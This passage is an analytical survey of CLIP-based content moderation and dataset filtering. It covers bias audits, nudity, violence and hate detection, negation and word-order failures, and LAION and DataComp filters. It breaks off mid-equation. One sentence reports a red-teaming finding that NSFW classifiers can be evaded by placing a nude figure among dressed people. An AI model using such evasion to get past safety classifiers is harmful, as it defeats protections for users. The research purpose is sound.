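Leu and colleagues used mostly ordinary photographs, so almost every flag was a mistake. Nude art is a harder test because the nudity is real and the question is whether it is sexual. For *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) obtained 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023, 80 of them on Instagram. They added 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online collection of mostly older art, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. By their standard, all the art should pass and all the pornography should be blocked.

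They tested three classifiers, none of which uses CLIP features. NudeNet is an open-source nudity detector, OpenNSFW2 is based on a model from Yahoo, and Private Detector comes from the dating app Bumble. As an alternative, they tried zero-shot classification with an OpenCLIP model and ten phrases, five for pornography (such as "Obscene Nudity") and five for art (such as "Fine Art Nudity"). They classified each image using all ten phrases, giving more weight to those closer to the image.

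| Method | CLIP features | Censored art blocked | WikiArt nudes blocked | Pornography blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | No | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | No | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | No | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| OpenCLIP with ten phrases | Yes | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Of the three existing classifiers, Private Detector blocked the least art, but it also let through more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at telling art from pornography. NudeNet's results support this conclusion, since it caught 23.6 percentage points more of the pornography than Private Detector while blocking only 0.6 points more of the WikiArt nudes and 13.2 points more of the censored art.

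The CLIP method beat Private Detector on all three collections, so its advantage can't come from permissiveness alone. It blocked less art than NudeNet but missed 17.2 per cent of the pornography, compared with NudeNet's 4.2 per cent. The CLIP method's WikiArt score may also be inflated. Riccio and colleagues chose recent pornography that the classifiers were unlikely to have trained on, but the OpenCLIP model trained on two billion web images, which could easily include famous nudes captioned as art.

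Riccio and colleagues argue that combining images with text gives a classifier context. In their experiment, though, the only text was the ten category phrases. The model had to recognize "art" from the picture alone, without the work's title, the artist's explanation or the name of the gallery. It seems to have relied on style instead, since the pornography it missed mostly showed women in refined poses with careful lighting. With only these ten phrases, a breastfeeding photograph or a picture from a breast examination would also have to count as either art or pornography.

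The benchmark's standard is a choice. All three classifiers blocked 81 of the WikiArt nudes, including 11 by Zinaida Serebriakova, who has only 53 works in the collection. All 81 are false blocks by Riccio and colleagues' standard, but a system would be right to label them under the policy in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, whose nudity label expressly covers art without sexual intent. An engineer who types "nudity" therefore builds the right kind of detector for a site that applies that policy, but the wrong kind, however accurate, for a site that follows Riccio and colleagues and needs to detect sexual content.

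### How one repair causes another fault

Riccio and colleagues also tried to improve the three classifiers by training them further on WikiArt nudes and Reddit pornography. All three then correctly classified more than 95 per cent of new images from those sources. But Private Detector blocked about 60 of the 143 censored artworks (42.1 per cent), up from 31 (21.5 per cent). NudeNet hardly changed, and OpenNSFW2 improved by less than 6 percentage points.

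The training images are a likely reason. The Reddit pictures were presumably almost all photographs and many of the WikiArt nudes were paintings, so a classifier could do well by telling photographs from paintings. About two thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings. A team that tested its new filter only on more Reddit and WikiArt images would have judged it a success, even though it censored more work by contemporary photographers.

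Classifiers miss a lot of sexual content. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) checked a nudity detector by hand on images chosen because the nudity was easy to see. The detector was 68 to 73 per cent accurate, and on two of the image sets it missed 21 and 25 per cent of the nudity. More capable models also miss some. In a test with 36,000 generated images, described in *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1 and 36 per cent of the nude and sexual content. One way to evade a classifier was to place a nude person in a group of dressed people.

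Lowering the threshold would catch some of these images, but with a detector like LAION's, most of the extra images blocked by mistake would probably be of women. The site could instead use a higher threshold for pictures of women, which would reduce those mistakes but let through more sexual images of women, including some posted without their consent. The site would also need software to guess the gender of everyone in every picture.

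Changing the encoder can have a similar side effect. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) introduces a version of CLIP retrained to reduce NSFW content, and gives examples of captions from a language model that receives images through either this version or ordinary CLIP. For an image of a woman in a dress, the ordinary CLIP caption dwelt on her breasts, while the SafeR-CLIP caption mentioned her pose and some flowers. But for a photograph of a naked woman on a bed, the ordinary CLIP caption said she was naked, while the SafeR-CLIP caption described her only as relaxed and comfortable. A moderator relying on the SafeR-CLIP caption wouldn't know that the picture contained nudity. These are a few selected examples and don't show how often this happens.

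A developer who wants to protect breastfeeding photographs could add the label "a mother breastfeeding her baby" to a nearest-label filter. This would probably keep the filter from flagging many of them, but pornography that imitates breastfeeding could also match the new label, just as pornography with refined poses and careful lighting apparently matched the art phrases. To learn how often each happens, the developer would have to test the filter on both kinds of picture before and after adding the label.

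## What audits find about violence, crime and hate

Unlike nudity, criminality isn't visible in a photo, so no embedding distance between a portrait and the word "criminal" is correct. Auditors instead check whether a model gives the label to some groups more often than to others. Violence is easier to see than guilt, but a picture often doesn't show who started it or why. Whether a picture is hateful can depend on who posts it and who sees it.

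### Faces labelled as dangerous

In OpenAI's FairFace test, adding the label "child" removed many crime and animal labels from children. The test also produced results by race. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports these for the original label list, without "child", and identifies the model as ViT-L/14, the encoder also used in Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

| Perceived race | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
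|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9 per cent of all the portraits but to 14.4 per cent of those showing Black people, almost twice the next highest rate. It gave crime labels to 16.5 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women.

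The crime column is more surprising, because White people have the highest rate. The label list may explain this, since each portrait got only its nearest label and the harmless labels all named a race and a gender. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* notes that CLIP links the word "white" to White people less strongly than it links other racial labels to the people they describe. In a separate test, OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP got the race right for 58.3 per cent of White people's portraits and 91.3 per cent of everyone else's. If "white man" is a poor match for a White man's portrait, "thief" can be the nearest label with a lower similarity score. The 24.9 per cent rate therefore doesn't mean that White faces lie closest to "thief", and a filter with a threshold for that one word could rank the groups quite differently.

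*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 incident in which Google's photo app labelled two Black friends as "gorillas". The researchers repeated OpenAI's test on more uniform pictures from the Chicago Face Dataset, which show 597 people with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The people pictured chose their own racial category. The labels were OpenAI's seven crime and animal labels and one harmless label, "human being". The study compared OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million LAION pairs with models of the same design trained on 2 billion. The table gives the share of each group that models of two of these designs labelled "criminal".

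| Group | ViT-B/32, 400 million | ViT-B/32, 2 billion | ViT-L/14, 400 million | ViT-L/14, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5% | 79.6% | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Latino men | 98.1% | 51.0% | 1.9% | 71.2% |
| White men | 89.2% | 33.3% | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| Asian men | 88.9% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 28.8% |
| Black women | 81.5% | 8.2% | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Latina women | 16.1% | 0.9% | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| White women | 9.4% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 23.3% |
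| Asian women | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |

More data lowered the share for every group in the smaller model but raised it for every group in the larger one, by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. In a third design, also smaller, the share fell for most groups but rose from 12.8 to 21.1 per cent for White women.

The paper's breakdown by label shows that in the larger model, the rise in "criminal" for Black men almost exactly matched a fall in "suspicious person", and their share of "human being" labels rose by only about one point. The model had already given most of these men a hostile label, and more data mainly changed which one. For White women, the share of "human being" labels fell by 56 points, and the share of the two hostile labels rose by the same amount. When the two hostile labels are counted together, extra data hurt White women most and left Black men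 about as badly off as before.

The rates are also high for all men in at least one model, which may be partly because of the test itself. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", and a blank face above a plain T-shirt looks like a police mugshot. Birhane and colleagues concede that other labels, or a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse their results. The animal labels scored close to zero at both data sizes, so OpenAI's non-human result did not recur. The racial gap in "criminal" is more robust, because every man was photographed under similar conditions and tested against the same eight labels, and Black men had a higher rate than White or Asian men in all four columns.

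### From "criminal" to "terrorist"

Three crime labels cover little of the vocabulary a moderation team might type. So-B-IT, the word list in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, has 374 words about crime, health, religion, work and other subjects. The researchers put each word into a prompt such as "a photo of a terrorist" and collected the 100 nearest FairFace portraits from each of four CLIP models. They also measured how strongly a prompt *c* goes with a group *G*:

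association(*c*, *G*) = (average cosine of *c* with *G* − average cosine of *c* with everyone else) / standard deviation of all cosines with *c*

The portraits nearest "terrorist" were mostly of Middle Eastern men. In an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the association between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern people was 1.05 standard deviations. The crime word most strongly associated with Black people was "felon" (0.37), with White people "psychopath" (0.32), and with Latino people "gang-related" (0.20). Every group has some word at the top of its list, so these three values are weak evidence of a stereotype. The value for "terrorist" is about three times the largest of them and fits what Girrbach and colleagues found in LAION-400M, where pictures of Middle Eastern people appeared unusually often with crime words and with negative captions in general.

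Of the four models, the one with extra training to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias but the most racial bias. It linked "terrorist" even more closely to Middle Eastern men than OpenAI's model did. The two models use different encoders, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the extra training.

Text-steerable encoders, a newer kind of model, can produce similar results without a joint embedding space. They take a picture and a phrase and return a heat map of where the phrase applies. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested one called SteerViT on grids of four synthetic people who differed only in race, and moved each person through all four positions. The model selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words (95 per cent confidence interval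 1.1 to 17.2), and 12.8 points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog". Given four women and the phrase "the man", it selected the Black woman 75.6 per cent of the time, when chance would be 25 per cent. In real photographs the crime effect was smaller, at 2.6 points, but still statistically significant.

SteerViT feeds text into an existing image encoder through six added layers. Its developers trained those layers on 2.27 million phrases, none of which contains "criminal", "thief" or "terrorist". On its own, the text encoder places crime words no closer to "Black" than it places occupation words. When Azizi and colleagues gave a crime prompt to the last two added layers and "the person" to the rest, they reproduced 93 per cent of the crime effect. CLIPSeg, a tool for outlining objects that builds on CLIP, showed no such effect on the same pictures. The audit therefore doesn't show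 where CLIP places Black people's faces, but it does show that developers can't rule out such an effect in a system by checking its encoders separately.

SteerViT also shares a fault with nearest-label filters. Its heat map always adds up to 100 per cent, so it highlights some part of the image even when the phrase names something that isn't there, such as "the pizza". The flatness of the map was barely better than chance at separating phrases the model should answer, such as "the police officer", from phrases it should refuse, such as "the criminal". The researchers added an option to highlight nothing and trained the model to use it. The new version almost always ranked the two kinds of phrase correctly, but at a cut-off of 0.5 it refused only 62 per cent of the sensitive words it hadn't seen in training.

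### What a red circle does to a face

If an image's similarity to "criminal" reflects how people present pictures of criminals, changing the presentation should change the score. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) drew a red circle around people in photographs. In one picture of a man and a woman, circling either person raised the scores for "missing person" and "suspected murderer".

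To test the effect on more than one picture, the researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 synthetic faces and 1,352 people cropped from ordinary photographs. The labels were neutral ("man", "woman", "person"), positive ("honest man" and so on) or criminal ("criminal", "thief", "suspicious person"). With the largest CLIP model, the circle raised the share of criminal labels from 63.9 to 80.9 per cent for the synthetic faces and from 29.8 to 47.9 per cent for the photographs. With three other models that have transformer image encoders, the share rose by between 10 and 32 percentage points. But with an older type of encoder, it fell by 5 points for the synthetic faces and rose by 4 for the photographs.

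Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned this from news and police pictures, in which editors circle suspects and missing people. They couldn't check OpenAI's full training set, but they searched a subset of about 6 million images with a classifier and confirmed only 70 with markings drawn on them. Rare markings could still matter, because the ideal score depends on relative frequencies. Most circles on the web may be harmless, but a circle will still bring a face closer to "suspect" if that word appears less often beside unmarked faces. A filter could then score the circled photo in a family's appeal for a missing teenager as more criminal than the same photo without the circle.

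### Pictures that share their violence

Separating the setting of a violent picture from its content is harder than removing a circle in an experiment. Photographs of an operation and of a stabbing both show blood, exposed flesh and a blade. A boxer's punch resembles an assault, a war film closely imitates a battlefield, and a history museum may display an execution photograph that the killers once sent home as a souvenir.

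A better label list could help with some of these cases more than others. Surgical drapes, boxing gloves and a referee are visible, so labels for surgery and boxing would probably prevent many harmless pictures from being blocked. No label can separate the museum's use of the execution photograph from the killers' use, because both used the same image. A news agency's photograph of a bombed street can pose the same problem if the bombers post it on their own channel as a boast. Leu and colleagues counted how often filters wrongly flag ordinary photographs for nudity, but comparable counts for violence in news, history, surgery, sport and fiction seem to be missing, so nobody can say which of these causes the most false blocks.

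Violent images also often show both the attacker and the victim. A site might let people document abuse they have suffered but forbid them to boast about abuse they have committed. A gate for the word "violence" treats both posts alike, because the picture is violent regardless of who hit whom. To make the gate follow the site's rule, a developer has to write longer prompts, and those work only if the model can distinguish "a man hits a woman" from "a woman hits a man".

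### Who did what to whom

Winoground is the standard test for this. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) explains that each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance.

Similar tests give the same result. *DisCoCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP was right 77.6 per cent of the time when the wrong option differed in its verb, but 57.9 per cent when the two captions swapped subject and object, as in "a woman holds a puppy" and "a puppy holds a woman". A model that ignores word order scores 50 per cent on the swapped captions. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), CLIP scores about 61 per cent on the swapped captions in another benchmark, SugarCrepe, where people score 99 per cent. The larger of the two CLIP models tested did no better than the smaller one.

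Some of these benchmarks have shortcuts. *Where Compositionality Hides* (2026) found that a rule based only on caption length correctly answers 98.8 per cent of SugarCrepe's "added object" questions but only 52.4 per cent of its swapped-object questions, which makes the swapped-object questions a fairer test. CLIP's limited success may still come partly from plausibility. A model can choose "a woman holding a puppy" over "a puppy holding a woman" without using the picture, because the first caption is far more likely. For violence, that would mean relying on who usually attacks whom in captions, which could mislead a moderator when the picture shows the reverse.

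This is partly because of how the score works. *BindCLIP* (2026) points out that two captions with the same content words have almost the same similarity to a picture. Comparing each word with each region of the picture doesn't solve this, because it detects which things are present but not which role each one has. Both captions can match "woman" and "puppy" to the same regions.

CLIP's embeddings do keep some information about who does what to whom. One Winoground item contrasts "a plant was harmed by another organism" with "another organism was harmed by a plant". Ordinary CLIP similarity fails to match each caption to the right picture. *Where Compositionality Hides* shows that it succeeds once the researchers remove what the two captions have in common, although this is one of a few successes they chose to show. Retraining CLIP with the method in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept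 Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) also raised its score on a word-order test by 21.9 points and on a test of relations by 14.4.

### "No violence"

Developers may also want to describe what a picture lacks. Suppose a team gives a nearest-label filter the labels "a street with violence" and "a street with no violence". The second label works only if the word "no" moves the label's embedding away from those of violent pictures.

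*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples that tests how well these models handle negation. In one task, the model chooses among four descriptions of a picture, such as "this image includes a dog" or "this image does not include a cat". Guessing would give 25 per cent, and the best CLIP model tested scored 39 per cent. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct description named something present in the picture, and 3 per cent when it named something absent.

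A score of 3 per cent is far worse than guessing, so the errors must be systematic. Many of the wrong options are false negations, such as "this image does not include a dog" for a picture of a dog. That option contains the word "dog" and the true statement about the cat doesn't, so a model that largely ignores "not" will choose the false one. Encoders with seven times as many parameters did no better, and neither did two newer designs, SigLIP and AIMV2.

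Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, criticise NegBench's other task, in which the model searches for a picture that fits a description. The benchmark accepts only one picture per description, although several may fit. They instead had a vision-language model judge the results, first on whether the scene was right and then on whether the unwanted object was absent. CLIP's top result had the right scene in 47.2 per cent of searches and met both conditions in 40.3 per cent, so the unwanted object was absent in about 85 per cent of the searches that found the right scene. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 3 per cent, because most pictures lack most objects and a model can often satisfy "no handbag" by luck.

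They also found that CLIP's text encoder registers negation. A simple classifier could tell ordinary captions from negated ones with at least 99 per cent accuracy from the encoder's internal values, but this information has little effect on the similarity score. Shifting those values in the direction the classifier had found, without retraining CLIP, raised the share of correct top results on 900 short queries from 44.9 to 54.3 per cent. Retraining CLIP on 12 million examples with negation had reached 53.1 per cent. *HANCLIP* (June 2026) still describes many modern models as near chance on queries with negation, though its method improves their search results.

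People seldom caption a picture with what isn't in it, so CLIP's training data has few examples of how "no" changes a caption's meaning. For now, a team would do better to describe its harmless pictures by what they show, such as "people shopping on a street". This doesn't help with a photograph of a banner that reads "no to violence", because CLIP can recognize text inside pictures and the banner might bring the photograph closer to "violence".

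### Searching for hate with hateful phrases

Hateful images often rely on text, symbols and stock characters, which CLIP can recognise to some extent. In *Understanding and Detecting Hateful Content using Contrastive Learning*, González-Pizarro and Zannettou (2022) used CLIP to search 5.8 million images from /pol/, a 4chan forum known for racist posts. They collected 326 antisemitic and 94 Islamophobic phrases that the forum's users had written, then measured how similar each image was to each phrase.

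To choose a threshold, the researchers took 10 of the phrases and 200 images for each, and labelled all 2,000 images themselves. They judged 291, or 14.55 per cent, to be antisemitic or Islamophobic. They had drawn half the images from those with a cosine above 0.25, although only about a tenth of all cosines were that high, so this percentage isn't an estimate of how much of the forum was hateful.

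A threshold of 0.3 worked best. It caught 80 per cent of the hateful images in the sample, and 47 per cent of the images it flagged were hateful. Applying the threshold to all 420 phrases and the whole collection gave worse results. About 92,000 images matched at least one phrase, and in a new sample of 2,000 of these, only 27.6 per cent were hateful. With 420 phrases, an image that isn't hateful has many more chances to match one by accident.

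They therefore required an image to match at least ten phrases. This cut the flagged images to about 21,000 and raised precision to 0.54, with 0.57 for antisemitic images and 0.43 for Islamophobic ones. But if the samples are representative, the stricter rule missed more than half of the roughly 25,000 hateful images that the looser one had flagged.

The final method had an accuracy of 81 per cent, but a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 78 per cent, because most of the images weren't hateful. Precision, the share of flagged images that were hateful, is the more useful figure. CLIP's precision was 0.54, while two purpose-built detectors reached at most 0.37. Their developers had trained them on other material, including memes about COVID-19 and American politics, so the comparison favours CLIP somewhat. CLIP's precision is good enough to help a researcher find examples,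 but if a site removed every flagged image, almost half of the removals would be mistakes. That share would probably be higher on most sites, where hateful images are rarer than on /pol/.

One of the most popular images that CLIP matched to Islamophobic phrases was a false match that compared Americans with Europeans and happened to contain the name "Muhammad". Another popular image, matched to antisemitic phrases, showed a cartoon frog in a swastika T-shirt. The researchers counted the frog as a false match because they required clear hostility towards Jews. Many moderators would remove it, and the measured precision would have been higher if they had done the labelling.

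### One picture, two acts

More careful labelling might settle the case of the frog, but some disputes are about what someone does with a picture. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, argue that a text or image is never toxic by itself. What can be toxic is an event in which a particular audience receives it in a particular context. They write such an event as *e* = (*x*, *C*, *a*), where *x* is the text or image, *C* the context and *a* the audience. Its toxicity combines two quantities between 0 and 1:

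τ(*e*) = g( ν(*e*), σ(*e*) )

Here ν is how far the audience thinks the act breaks its norms, and σ is how much stress the act causes the audience. The function g must be 0 if either ν or σ is 0, and one simple choice is their product.

The Nazis made gay prisoners wear a pink triangle in concentration camps, and gay-rights campaigners later adopted it as their own symbol. For a photograph of the triangle on a Pride march poster, ν might be 0.1 and σ 0.1, for a product of 0.01. If someone sends the same photograph to a gay colleague as a threat, ν might be 0.9 and σ 0.8, for a product of 0.72. A gate that compares the photograph with the word "hateful" computes the same cosine both times, so no threshold can pass the first use and block the second.

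Counter-speech raises the same difficulty. Someone who reposts an antisemitic cartoon to explain what is wrong with it may need to show the whole cartoon, so the image can be identical to the original. The caption would help a moderator a great deal, but a gate that uses only the image embedding ignores it. Adding the caption's embedding would improve the gate, though a caption like "this is not acceptable" depends on "not", the word that CLIP-style models handle worst.

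If the regular readers of a forum like /pol/ enjoy an antisemitic image, they perceive no violation and feel no stress, so under the theory its toxicity for them is zero. Berezin and colleagues can avoid this by including Jewish people in the audience, since they allow a system's designers to choose whose reactions count and to give more weight to the people an image targets. But the result then depends largely on that choice, and the designers have to defend it as they would a written definition of hate. Measuring stress is also a problem, because it could require intrusive data about users, and people can organise to report a post that merely annoys them.

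A platform can use the test this theory suggests without adopting the whole theory. It can keep the picture fixed, change who posts it and why, and check whether the decision changes when it should. An image-only gate fails this test because its decision depends only on the picture. Berezin and colleagues think a system that lacks the context should flag its decision as uncertain or send the post to a person, but a cosine of 0.31 doesn't show which posts need that treatment.

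## Similarity scores that select training data and reward image generators

When a photo-sharing site uses a similarity score to screen uploads, each decision affects one post. The score has a much wider effect when developers use it to choose the pictures and captions that train a new model, or to adjust what an image generator produces. In both of these uses, distances in one model's embedding space help shape another model, whose users may never hear of the first.

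### Filtering the web with CLIP

Alt-text is an unreliable source of captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1 per cent of images had no alt-text and that 10.9 per cent of those with alt-text had something useless, such as the word "blank". Dataset builders therefore use CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, keep the pairs that score above a cut-off, and train a new model on them.

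The cut-off was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of the larger LAION-5B. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing ways of filtering data, keeps the top 30 per cent of its pool, which gives a cut-off of 0.281 with a smaller CLIP encoder and 0.243 with a larger one. Most pairs fall below the cut-off, and LAION-5B kept only 5.85 billion of about 50 billion. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still describes the LAION family as the most common data for open replications of CLIP.

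CLIP's scores reflect which captions and pictures went together in OpenAI's unpublished dataset, so the filter would tend to favour pairs that resemble that dataset, as Hong and colleagues suspect it does. Girrbach and colleagues counted captions in LAION-400M, where every pair had already passed the filter, so part of the racial imbalance they found in crime words may come from OpenAI's CLIP and not from the web. *LAION-400M* (2021) published each surviving pair's score, but measuring the filter's contribution would require counting the discarded pairs too.

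### How developers choose the cut-off

Developers mostly choose a cut-off by training models on differently filtered data and comparing their benchmark results. *DataComp* (2023) reports such a comparison for a pool of about 1.28 billion pairs, scored with the smaller encoder. The table gives the results out of 100.

| Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval tests | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
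| Top 10% | 54.3 | 43.5 | 48.3 |
| Top 20% | 57.8 | 46.3 | 51.5 |
| Top 30% | 57.8 | 47.5 | 52.7 |
| Top 40% | 56.0 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Top 50% | 54.6 | 48.4 | 50.5 |

Keeping 30 per cent of the pairs gave the best average score, but retrieval, which means finding the picture for a caption or the caption for a picture, was still improving at 50 per cent. A team that cared mainly about image search would therefore have kept at least 200 million more pairs than a team that cared about the average.

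The choice of benchmark can also determine which kinds of images are kept. When the researchers took the pairs that passed the 30 per cent cut-off and kept only those whose images resembled ImageNet's, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 5.4 points, while the average rose by 0.1. None of these tests measures who is in the images or what those people are called in the captions.

### The astronaut and the housewife

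Birhane and colleagues, whose searches of LAION-400M returned pornography, also tested the 0.3 cut-off on a photograph of Eileen Collins, an American astronaut who piloted a space shuttle in 1995. The caption "This is a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" scored 0.28, while one that called her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit with the American flag" scored 0.31. The filter would have discarded the photograph with the true caption and kept it with the false one. At a logit scale of 100, the gap of 0.03 means that the false caption counts as a match about 20 times as strong.

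Birhane and colleagues attribute the gap to gender bias in CLIP. But the second caption also mentions her smile and her orange suit, which are both in the picture, and those correct details may have raised its score more than "housewife" lowered it. A better test would compare captions that differ by only one word.

Their other example is harder to explain this way. For Barack Obama's official portrait, a caption repeating the conspiracy theory that he was born in Kenya scored above 0.3, while a plain description of him as a former president scored below 0.3. A portrait doesn't show where someone was born. The most likely reason is that web pages often mention Kenya beside pictures of Obama, whether to spread the theory or to debunk it.

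In its documentation for CLIP, OpenAI ruled out any deployed use at the time because the model's behaviour varied so much with the labels it was given. Image generators with tens of millions of users were later trained on a public dataset built using CLIP, though building the dataset may not have looked like deployment.

### Who gets filtered out

Hand-picked captions can show that a filter makes mistakes, but not how often. Hong and colleagues filtered DataComp's smallest pool, which has 12.8 million pairs, using the larger CLIP encoder and the 0.243 cut-off. The pool doesn't record who is in the pictures, so they inferred it. They searched captions for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "women". They ran Amazon's face-analysis service on 100,000 images and used its guesses of gender and age for the roughly 11,000 that showed one face. For race, they compared the CLIP embeddings of those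 faces with embeddings of portraits of people who had stated their race. They also identified the language of the captions and the countries of the websites.

The filter discarded captions with LGBTQ+ words much more often than captions with other identity words. Hong and colleagues note that filters for toxic text have the same tendency, although nobody trained CLIP to detect toxicity. A simpler explanation may be that a photograph rarely shows whether someone is gay or bisexual, so even a true caption that says so matches the picture poorly.

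English captions passed the filter far more often than others. They made up 35.5 per cent of the pool, and 48 per cent of them passed. Since 30 per cent of all pairs passed, English must have made up about 57 per cent of the filtered data, and only about one in five of the other captions passed. One would expect this from a model trained on English text, but LAION also used CLIP to filter its multilingual data. Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates, though among English captions alone that gap was smaller and didn't always appear.

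Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a filter discards more of a group that was already scarce. There were 42.1 per cent more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 63.9 per cent more afterwards. Women's share fell from about 41 to about 38 per cent because their pictures passed the filter 3.8 percentage points less often than men's. Below age 20, however, pictures of girls and young women were both more common and more likely to pass than those of boys and young men, while above 20 the reverse was true.

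The idea that the filter favours the largest group fits gender and language better than race. White people made up about two thirds of the faces, but their pictures passed the filter less often than those of Black and Latino people and more often than those of Asian people.

The audit can't show that CLIP discarded a picture because of who was in it. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website, presumably because they sell pictures by describing them accurately. Pictures of a group that appears more often on these sites will pass more often even if the filter isn't biased. The new model's training data lacks the discarded pictures either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better captions from more kinds of website would help if the disparity comes from where the pictures were posted, while a less biased filter would help if it comes from CLIP.

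### Explicit material that passed both filters

Before anyone applied the CLIP filter, DataComp's builders had removed the pairs that their NSFW classifiers flagged. Hong and colleagues used a commercial database to look up the websites behind about 400,000 of the remaining pairs. Of these, 4,104 came from sites the database classed as NSFW, a category that also covers violence and extremism. The CLIP filter kept 1,038 of those, or about 25 per cent, which is not much below the rate for all pairs.

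The researchers read the captions of the 4,104 and found 211 that were sexually explicit, 11 of which survived both filters. Some of the explicit captions contained words like "teen" and "schoolgirl", and the researchers chose not to look at any of the images. The audit therefore shows that explicit text got through, along with pictures from sites that host explicit material, but not how many of the pictures were explicit.

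Only 5 per cent of the explicit captions passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30 per cent of all captions. Nobody designed the filter to remove explicit captions. It may have done so because pornographic sites fill their alt-text with search terms that don't describe the picture. But the 11 captions extrapolate to roughly 250,000 to 450,000 in DataComp's full pool of 12.8 billion. Hong and colleagues also cite an investigation that found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, some of which LAION's NSFW detector had missed. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023.

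### Filtering for beauty

Builders of image generators often also filter pictures by how good they look. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small network that scores a CLIP image embedding, nominally from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with it, and researchers still use it to grade generated images.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audited the predictor on three collections. The first was LAION's set of about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues compared the captions of the whole set with those of the roughly 625,000 images above 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Captions mentioning women were over-represented in the top group, and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Words for women appeared in 15,706 of the top captions, "gay" in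 102, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians did better than mentions of Jews and Muslims.

Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. Of these, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints and 72 were oil paintings. None came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian collections. They describe this as an "imperial gaze". But only one of the 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art reached 6.5, so much of the gap may come from flat pictures scoring higher than photographs of objects, as they partly acknowledge.

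The third collection, 81,444 works from WikiArt, is a better test of taste because nearly all of it is painting. The predictor gave scores of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, but to only one of Picasso's 762. It favoured realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits. Only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, a far lower rate than for portraits, so the preference for captions about women doesn't seem to be a preference for nudity.

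To explain these results, Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings used to train the predictor. About 60 per cent of its training images were photographs from an English-language competition site, rated by its members between 2002 and 2012. Another 34 per cent were AI-generated pictures rated by volunteers, 50 of whom supplied 87.4 per cent of the ratings. Eighteen people rated the rest, a set of images with logos. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, decided how to combine the three sources and said he did so according to his "subjective taste".

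The sources measured different things. Members of the competition site judged how well a photograph suited that week's theme, while the volunteers scored each picture by itself. Training also used each image's average rating, which hides disagreement, and the photographs that divided the competition's voters tended to be the unconventional ones. The predictor thus learned to recognise a few hobbyists' preferences from CLIP embeddings, and its scores became a general measure of beauty.

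### How a score steers an image generator

An image generator starts with random noise and turns it into a picture that fits a prompt. The simplest way to use a score is to generate several pictures and show the user only the one that scores highest. A developer can also fine-tune the generator, adjusting its parameters so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. A third method, ReNO, leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the noise. At each step *t*, it computes

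ε₍ₜ₊₁₎ = ε₍ₜ₎ + η ∇[ K(ε₍ₜ₎) + λ R(G(ε₍ₜ₎, *p*), *p*) ]

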